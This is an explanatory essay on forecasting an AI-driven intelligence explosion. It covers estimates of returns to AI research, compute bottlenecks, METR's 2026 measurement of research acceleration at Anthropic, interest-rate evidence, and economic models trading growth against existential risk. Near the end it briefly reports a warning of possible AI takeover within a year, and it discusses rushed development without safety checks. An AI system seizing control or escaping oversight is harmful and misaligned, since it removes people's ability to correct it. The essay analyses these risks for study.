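Eth and Davidson start from the premise that training a leading AI system takes far more computing power than running it. A company that can train one can then use the same chips to run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies, a number they expected to reach many millions within a few years. So the first systems able to do all AI research might do far more of it than people do now. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on r.

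The best data Eth and Davidson found came from computer vision. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed to train an image recognition system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of researchers and estimated r at 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and got 4, but they advise readers to treat this figure with great caution.

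They then raised the estimates, because efficiency data exclude improvements made after the main training run and most gains in what AI can do. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They cut that to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed chip supply, because the historical gains came while researchers were getting more chips every year.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Tom Houlden, August 2025) turns this range into a forecast. It starts from the same 1.4 and adjusts it in five steps.

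| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other gains after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| No new, larger scales of hardware at which to find easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements used up before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

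The final figure is close to the first only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Leaving out the doubling for better capabilities would give about 0.6, and leaving out the correction for new scales of hardware would give about 2.1. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates.

Their equation also differs slightly from the simple one. Research effort combines AI labor with computing power for experiments, each with an exponent of 0.5, so the effective λ is half of 0.6, or 0.3. With β at 0.25, r is again 1.2, but each doubling of software now raises the growth rate by only about 3.5%.

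Before any of that feedback, progress speeds up once, when AI takes over the research. Forethought supposes that 30 AI systems replace each researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies research labor by 900 but speeds up progress only about 15-fold. Having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace about 2.8-fold, because they duplicate some of each other's work and compete for the same chips. Thinking 30 times faster avoids the duplication but not the shortage of chips, and raises the pace about another 5.5-fold. A survey of five AI researchers implied a software speed-up of 10 to 28 times, depending on how the interviewer phrased the question. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, in part because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easier improvements.

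Software also can't improve forever. A person learns from birth to adulthood with something like 10^24 computational operations, and Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take about 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore make training 10,000 times more efficient. They think AI could go well beyond that, since people see little data in a lifetime and spend much of that time on irrelevant things. They put the total room for improvement, including the gap to human learning, at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, but concede that this part involves a lot of guesswork. In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit.

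The forecast is a 60% chance that software improvements alone compress at least three years of recent AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that they compress at least ten. The chance that they compress at least three years of progress into four months is about 40%, and the chance for at least ten years is about 10%. Software has supplied about half of recent progress, so it would have to make six years' worth of software progress to match three years of overall progress on its own.

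Much of the result comes from the initial jump. An eightfold jump in the pace of software progress, if sustained, is enough by itself to produce about four years of overall progress in one year. With every input at its median, feedback raises the pace by only another quarter to a third before r drops below 1, which happens once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit. Feedback matters more for the extreme outcomes, which require both high returns and a distant limit.

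Eth and Davidson argue that the months needed to train each new generation of AI need not rule out such speeds, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, they could cut training time to a third and still put ten times as much effective compute into the new system. When Davidson and Houlden added this to the model, the probabilities barely changed. Letting AI's contribution build up gradually instead of arriving in one jump made more difference, raising the chance of ten years of progress in one year from about 20% to about 30%.

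The scenario also assumes that nobody pauses to understand new systems or check that they are safe, so its pace of software improvement is closer to what is possible than to what a careful company would allow.

### GATE and the choice of how much to invest

Forethought fixes the number of chips, and the Full Takeoff Model assumes a rising path for spending. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates investment within the model. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. The planner can invest in chips, hardware and software research, or ordinary capital.

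Investment increases effective compute, which is used to train and run AI. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of tasks, and more compute for running AI supplies more "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do. Output then rises, and the planner has more to invest. Expanding too quickly costs extra because new chip plants and data centers take time to build.

GATE improves on earlier takeoff models by making investment depend on what AI is expected to earn. If full automation is close and would make the economy many times larger, it makes sense to spend enormous sums now. This reasoning led to the $25 trillion of optimal AI investment for 2025, far more than actual spending. The basic version gives the planner perfect foresight, but real investors don't know how much computing power full automation will take. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about this and lets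 it learn from results. Another accounts for companies investing too little in research because others share the benefits.

GATE leaves out data shortages and technological progress unrelated to AI. It also assumes a fixed list of tasks, with no new ones appearing as AI takes over old ones. More importantly for takeoff, it uses the same kind of research equation for software and hardware, so it still needs a good estimate of r, even with a better account of investment.

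### How well anyone has measured r

Estimates of r divide growth in software efficiency by growth in research effort, and both are hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues collect three estimates of annual efficiency growth for language models. The first is threefold and covers the main stage of training. The other two cover the entire training process: one is 3.5-fold, and the other, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is tenfold. If research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues roughly assume, r is 1, 1.1 or 2.1, respectively.

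Research effort is no easier to measure. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, and counting staff at the leading companies misses the university research those companies use. If outside research grew more slowly than company staff, counting only the staff overstates the growth in research effort and so makes the estimate of r too low.

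The table compares the main estimates. Most of the ranges are 90% or 95% intervals.

| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Epoch AI, used by Forethought | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
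| Forethought, August 2025 | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Every range includes 1 except the one for language models, the most relevant technology. That is some evidence for acceleration, but the estimate doesn't account for the growth in computing power over the same period. The estimates also measure slightly different things. Some measure the computing power needed to train a system, and others the computing power needed to run it. The number of AI researchers depends on how much computing power is needed to run each one.

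Dividing the growth rates also gives r only if research effort caused the progress. In these data, researchers had more chips for running experiments every year. If the additional chips caused much of the progress, the historical ratio overstates how much AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

### Whether researchers can make up for missing experiments

New ideas in AI usually need testing, which takes computing power. A million AI researchers who share today's chips can run only as many experiments as those chips allow. Their progress therefore depends on how easily thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages double relative to the price of computing power, companies use four times as much computing power per researcher when σ is 2, but keep the ratio the same when σ is 0, because each researcher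 then needs a fixed amount.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software progress alone can cause an intelligence explosion, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers. The table gives their conditions in terms of λ and β.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for a software explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ greater than β, so r above 1 |
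| σ exactly 1 | λ times labor's exponent greater than β |
| σ below 1 | β below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

Forethought's August forecast assumes that σ is exactly 1. When σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Capped effort is like a constant human workforce, so progress eventually slows if β is above zero. Whitfill and Wu consider a β below zero fairly implausible because it would have let human researchers set off an explosion without AI.

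They then tried to measure σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If the companies responded by using much more of it per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. Their estimate was 2.58, well above the threshold.

But useful experiments may need more computing power as the leading models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of the leading models, instead of raw computing power, they got an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

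So the same data allow an explosion or rule it out, depending on how one defines an experiment. There are also only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI that year, in which final training runs used only 10% of research and development computing power. The error would matter little if the true ratio was constant. If the ratio changed over time, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong, because that estimate assumes the number of large experiments a company could run stayed constant.

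Forethought has several replies to the bottleneck objection. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labor could find bugs before an experiment starts, choose better experiments and stop them as soon as the result is clear. And some kinds of progress, such as better prompting, need little computing power.

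The argument that experiments will need less compute works if researchers can keep testing ideas on models of a fixed ability. It fails if they need to test near the frontier, as Whitfill and Wu point out, because more efficient software improves the frontier model as much as it improves the experiments. The more promising reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments, but the GPT-4 example concerns how performance changes with scale. It doesn't show that a new algorithm that works in a small model will also work in a large one.

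A bottleneck may also matter less in the first year than in the long run, so progress could be very fast for a while before it slowed, even with a σ below 1. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a value often used in economics, equivalent to a σ of about 0.83. If labor and computing power start with equal weight, unlimited AI labor would make research at most about 30 times faster. Forethought's 900-fold increase in labor would make it about ten times faster, close to the median jump of 8 in its August forecast.

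Some critics think that even this value overstates the bottleneck, because the ratio of computing power to AI researchers has already changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this argument persuasive when the input is raw computing power, but less so when it is near-frontier experiments.

An experiment could settle more than further argument. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labor and computing power research teams get, then compare the results. Since this would be expensive, they also propose cheaper alternatives in which companies vary the amount of AI labor, or ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

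### Estimates from 2026

Recent models drop the assumption that AI has already taken over all research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research group, an intelligence explosion requires AI to need less compute for the tasks it can do and to keep taking over tasks from people, both quickly enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the remaining human tasks hold research back. Taking over more tasks without becoming more efficient spreads a fixed stock of chips over more work, so the supply of AI labor doesn't grow.

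For each condition, Tadepalli calculates a return that must be above 1. To estimate how fast AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli uses the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the spread of test task lengths, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work it previously couldn't. After allowing for the part of this trend that comes from extra chips, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45. The return for efficiency, which corresponds to r, is only 1.07. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that pick each input at random from its plausible range. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments.

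The largest source of uncertainty is how fast AI software becomes more efficient. Tadepalli combines four estimates. The highest, a 3.2-fold improvement a year, is based on the falling price of running AI at a fixed level of performance and would by itself make r about 1.4. The lowest, about 9% a year, would make r about 0.1.

The low figure comes from a team that retrained older AI designs with and without individual innovations. Of the almost 7,000-fold efficiency gain they traced between 2012 and 2023, all but a factor of about 2.6 came from methods that help large models much more than small ones. If AI software always improves this way, a company with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of gains. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may have looked for methods that work at larger scales because they expected to have more chips, and might find different ones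 if they knew the supply was fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop is today. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A 2.7-fold gain in effective compute, whether from chips or software, has raised scores on the index by about 6.5 points. With a return to research of about 1, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5).

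Studies in early 2025 found no clear productivity benefit from AI. Anthropic's models had improved by about 16 points since then when its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI. That is about 9% per point, too little for self-sustaining acceleration. The staff probably overstated the gain, and a given percentage increase in researchers' productivity raises total research effort by a smaller percentage, because experiments also need chips. But 9% is an average, and AI became steadily more useful over the period. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of them would have added about 19%.

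## What the takeoff models did to AI timelines

A software feedback loop needs AI systems that can already do most AI research. Forethought's forecast starts when such systems arrive and doesn't predict when that will be. People who do predict the date have mostly extended trends in what AI systems can do. Growth economics can change the date they predict, since AI that helps with research brings later milestones closer. It can also change what they expect afterward, such as whether superintelligence follows in months or decades.

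The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has used growth economics in both ways. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, which put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind the scenario did.

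### From coding to superintelligence in three stages

The model combines benchmark trends, growth economics and a good deal of judgment.

| Stage | Milestone at the end | From trends and judgment | From growth economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | Automated Coder: a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | How fast AI manages longer coding tasks, and how long those tasks must get | How much coding labor and experiments improve software, with diminishing returns |
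| Automating research taste | Superhuman AI Researcher: human researchers are no longer needed | How fast AI acquires good research judgment | How much faster coding helps when computing power for experiments is scarce |
| Feedback loop | Superintelligence | How much better the top researchers are than typical ones | Whether AI improves faster than ideas get harder to find |

The coding stage starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the software tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. This "time horizon" has doubled every few months. The forecasters guess what horizon an AI needs to replace a whole coding staff, and calculate when the trend will reach it. In the model, the horizon depends on effective compute rather than directly on the date, so the milestone comes later if companies add chips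 or staff more slowly, and sooner if AI speeds up software research.

Faster coding lets researchers run experiments sooner, but they still have to know which ones are worth running. The group calls this skill research taste, which includes choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. To estimate how fast AI will acquire it, the group looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures.

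Forethought's feedback loop works by adding AI researchers, while the one in the AI Futures Model depends mainly on better research taste. A researcher with better judgment makes more progress per experiment, which speeds up research even if the number of experiments can't increase. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh diminishing returns, each doubling in the speed of research takes less time than the last.

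With median inputs, taste alone doesn't sustain an explosion. Each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, whereas in the AI 2027 model each took about 30% less time. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about six and a half years in the new model and less than ten months in the old one. In 38% of the simulations, though, doublings kept getting faster. The model also includes growth in the supply of chips, which continues either way. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, put the chance of superintelligence within one year of full coding automation at 30%, and within three years at 60%.

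### Why full coding automation moved back

With Lifland's median inputs, the AI 2027 model's forecast date for an AI that matches the best human coders was January 2027, if the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. The new model's date was December 2031. The group attributed about one year of the difference to revised inputs, mostly for the time horizon, and another to slower expected growth in a leading company's chips and staff. Counting computing power for experiments as a separate research input added a third year. The remaining two years came from a smaller effect of AI assistance before coding is fully automated.

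Part of those two years comes from correcting a mistake that a growth economist would recognize. In the old model, the forecasters had unknowingly assumed that if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would permanently improve twice as fast. This is Romer's 1990 assumption that β is zero, which Jones rejected in 1995. The forecasters also lowered their estimate of how much early AI systems speed up research, partly because they found a bug.

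Growth economics therefore accounts for one to three of the five years, and it made the forecast later. That is a sizable effect, but some of the guessed inputs matter just as much. When Kokotajlo changed only the growth of the time horizon, from faster-than-exponential to exponential, the forecast for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. Using the faster recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030.

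New data can have an even larger effect. With its original settings, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model predicted 2040. When the AI Futures group put in recent figures for computing power and algorithmic progress and kept the same growth equations, the model's median dates fell in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### The forecasts of April and August 2026

The group revised its forecasts several times in 2026. The table shows each forecaster's median date for an Automated Coder.

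| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In April, the main reason was faster progress on coding tasks. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, switched to a new version of METR's tests, which showed a faster trend, and found that the latest models were keeping up with it. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he was so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the forecast arrival of an Automated Coder about six months closer.

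They also considered how accurate the 2027 scenario had been so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found progress on quantitative measures running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. None of these reasons for the April revision involved a new estimate of diminishing returns.

By August the group had found two alternatives to extrapolating the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolated AI company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They preferred coding uplift. The simple version of that method assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that the excess doubled every five months and that an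 Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

The next table changes one of these inputs at a time.

| Inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed instead of 20 | September 2028 |
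| Current uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | spring 2030 |

Each of the alternatives has some support. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. In the full AI Futures Model, the necessary uplift is 32. A METR study of software developers found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them most were less willing to take part.

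The time horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same three people chose the inputs to all of them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. The group described its timelines as only slightly shorter overall, although Kokotajlo's median had moved about seven months earlier. These dates also assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

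One change in August made the very fastest takeoffs less likely. The model now accounted for the need to train a new system before a company can benefit from most software improvements.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

In November the forecasts moved much further, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or to 3.

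The published evidence comes mostly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had been rising by about 15 points a year, then began rising by about 29 a year, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimated the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

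METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Outsiders would need much the same information to estimate β or how well AI labor can substitute for experiments. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration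 over the next year, but readers can't check this.

Anthropic's own figures were similar. In August it had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. This agreement makes an error in METR's analysis of the benchmark scores less worrying, but it isn't independent evidence, since nearly all the data came from Anthropic.

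### Other explanations for the acceleration

The most interesting objection is that Anthropic was catching up. The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These models are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Growth in the industry's best scores did not speed up twice. The same advance in training may therefore have reached Anthropic later, with little help from AI systems doing research.

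Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some support to the precedent. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers also fits the idea that part of Anthropic's gain was catch-up. But METR saw evidence on the causes that nostalgebraist didn't, and it allowed for other factors at the start of the acceleration. METR's 80% also applies to October 2026, a year later.

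Other critics wondered whether the change came from one exceptionally good model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which appeared in 2026 and scored well above its predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change in speed, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted well. If so, the acceleration is real but smaller than METR's central estimate.

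These differences greatly affect forecasts. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, AI alone has made it only about 1.3 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026, so the lower result would not have been very surprising.

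### What a doubled pace implies

Growth economics helps show why doubled progress would be a bigger change than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from METR's result how much research labor AI must be adding. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

AI capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. If both used to contribute equally and only software has sped up, software must improve about three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty. Software research needs experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments is unchanged, labor must increase by the square of the desired speed-up, which is a factor of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need ever more help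 to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally reported twelve times.

The calculation assumes that labor can replace experiments fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 1. At 0.83, a value Davidson has considered, tripling the speed of software progress takes about 12 times as much labor instead of 9. If σ is close to zero, no amount of labor would be enough, and the acceleration would need another explanation. The match with the staff's figure is mildly reassuring, but people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

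In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put AI's contribution at 1.7, which they called five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of one before 2029. A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to reach than an Automated Coder, so the revision was larger than a comparison with the August table suggests.

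They checked the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Davidson's simple takeoff model, if software progress alone can explode | some time in 2027 |
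| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's result | February 2027 |

Only the last two include the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The other three also give 2027 or 2028, so the new date depends more on recent trends than on growth economics. But extending a trend in research taste can't show what happens once AI has passed the best human researchers, so the group relied on the AI Futures Model for that stage. The group put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, which leaves very little time between the two milestones. In Davidson's model, superintelligence would arrive in about a year if software progress alone can drive an intelligence explosion. A small change in the returns to research could lengthen the period after the 2027 date from months to years without changing the date itself.

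The February result deserves some caution too. Under the model, the observed acceleration had been very unlikely, and discarding the runs that don't match it can correct the inputs but not a flaw in the equations. Adding a second condition, that AI's contribution was only 1.2 in May, made the forecast slower. The authors reached no firm conclusion about why their earlier forecast had failed.

Forecasters outside the group also revised their timelines, though not always by as much. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting to METR's report.

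### What interest rates suggest

Some economists have tried to infer timelines from financial markets, which requires neither benchmarks nor an estimate of r. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made the argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. Halperin later worked with Davidson on the 2026 condition for explosive growth. They start from a standard relation:

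real interest rate = ρ + θg + δ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, θ measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer, and δ is the hazard rate for extinction. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, expected growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3%. If expected growth rises to 30%, the rate rises to 31%. People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer soon or to die soon, so expecting either a good or a bad outcome from advanced AI should raise real interest rates before the AI arrives.

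In early 2023, when the three economists first published the argument, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded only about 1.5%. They concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI for decades or the market was badly wrong.

Low interest rates are better evidence against near-certainty of explosive growth or extinction than against a modest probability of either. Suppose that either outcome would make a bond's future payment almost worthless to its owner. A 10% chance of this within 30 years adds only about a third of a percentage point to the yearly rate on a 30-year bond, while a 50% chance adds 2.3 points. For a ten-year bond, a 50% chance that either happens well before the bond pays out adds nearly 7 points, which would be hard to miss.

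Critics doubt that the market would reflect such beliefs even if some investors held them. A trader who correctly predicts extinction could not enjoy the profit afterward, and those who expect explosive growth may not control enough money to move the market. Expecting powerful AI could also push interest rates down, if people fear that it will take their jobs and save more so that they own assets first.

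In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means investors became less confident of rapid growth or less worried about extreme outcomes, an odd response to impressive new AI. A rise in yields would also be ambiguous, because heavy government borrowing and spending on data centers can raise interest rates even if nobody expects explosive growth.

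## Economists' models of growth against existential risk

In the interest-rate equation, investors try to predict the hazard rate δ. Governments and AI companies can also change it, by slowing down or by spending money on safety. A few growth economists have tried to calculate how much growth is worth giving up for a lower δ. They write little about how to make AI safer, and usually represent that problem with one or two numbers that nobody has measured.

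### Why richer societies should want more safety

*Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) starts from the observation that some inventions save lives while others, such as bioengineered viruses, threaten them. An early draft (Jones 2010) compares growth to Russian roulette, because almost every new idea raises consumption, but there is a tiny chance that one will kill a large part of the population. This raises the question of whether a society should ever stop pursuing growth.

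The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Jones writes this as γ, and it is the same quantity as θ in the interest-rate equation. With γ = 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has a ceiling however much people consume. By contrast, an extra year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, because they can spend it in greater comfort.

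In Jones's simplest model, faster growth means a higher risk of death. If γ is below 1, the best policy is to keep growing forever, even though the catastrophe will eventually happen. If γ is 1 or more, the value of life rises faster than consumption, and society should slow growth as it gets richer until growth stops. A more detailed version lets society move researchers into life-saving inventions, which slows growth, for instance from 4% to 1% a year, but never ends it.

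### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

Leopold Aschenbrenner built on this model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which argues that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", rich enough to build dangerous technology but not rich enough to spend much on safety. Risk rises with total consumption and falls with spending on mitigation. Faster growth therefore raises the risk at first, but it also brings forward the time when people are willing to pay for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that the higher yearly risk may be worth it because there are fewer risky years. Aschenbrenner also found that if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish steeply, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable.

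In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) separate two arguments for faster technological progress, one of which requires no economics. Suppose humanity has to pass through a range of technology that is dangerous to possess, with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year. The total risk is about 18% if this takes 100 years, and about 10% if progress is twice as fast and it takes 50. Stopping within that range is a poor choice in the long run, because even a hazard rate of 0.1% a year adds up to a 63% risk over 1,000 years.

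The other argument is about policy. Let x be the share of potential consumption that people actually consume, with the rest given up for safety. Then

hazard rate = constant × A^a × x^b

where a measures how much better technology raises the danger and b how much restraint lowers it. With a = 1 and b = 2, a society that doubles its technology but keeps its old level of consumption halves x. The hazard rate doubles because of the technology and falls to a quarter because of the restraint, so overall it halves. Early on, people are poor and the best choice is to consume everything, so risk rises. Later they give up a growing share for safety, and risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the similar idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer.

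In their numerical example, γ is 1.5, technology grows at 2% a year and the hazard rate today is 0.1%. Risk keeps rising for about another 25 years. In the long run, consumption grows by only 0.8% a year, because the rest of the growth goes to safety, and the hazard rate falls by 0.4% a year. The chance that humanity survives from now on is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, so acceleration doesn't help very much even when all the assumptions hold.

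Those assumptions are demanding. Society must be able to lower the risk without becoming poorer, which requires b to be larger than a. γ must be above 1, or the hazard rate never falls fast enough for long-term survival to be possible. Policy must be roughly optimal, at least eventually, and the acceleration must speed up everything that affects risk by the same amount.

The last of these is a serious problem for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety tools improve with time, independently of other technology. Speeding up other technology can then reduce the chance of long-term survival from above zero to zero. If alignment research takes years and more computing power can't speed it up, AI is in a similar position. If AI systems can do the alignment research, it might speed up along with AI.

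The effect of speed also depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. In Russian roulette, pulling the trigger six times in a minute is no more dangerous than pulling it six times in an hour. If AI risk works like this, speed makes no difference unless the slower developer stops early. If rushing makes each new system more dangerous, speed raises the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect is ambiguous when the danger comes from development. In their model, good policy makes speed more likely to help, though they warn that their equation exaggerates how easily one safety effort can cover several experiments at once.

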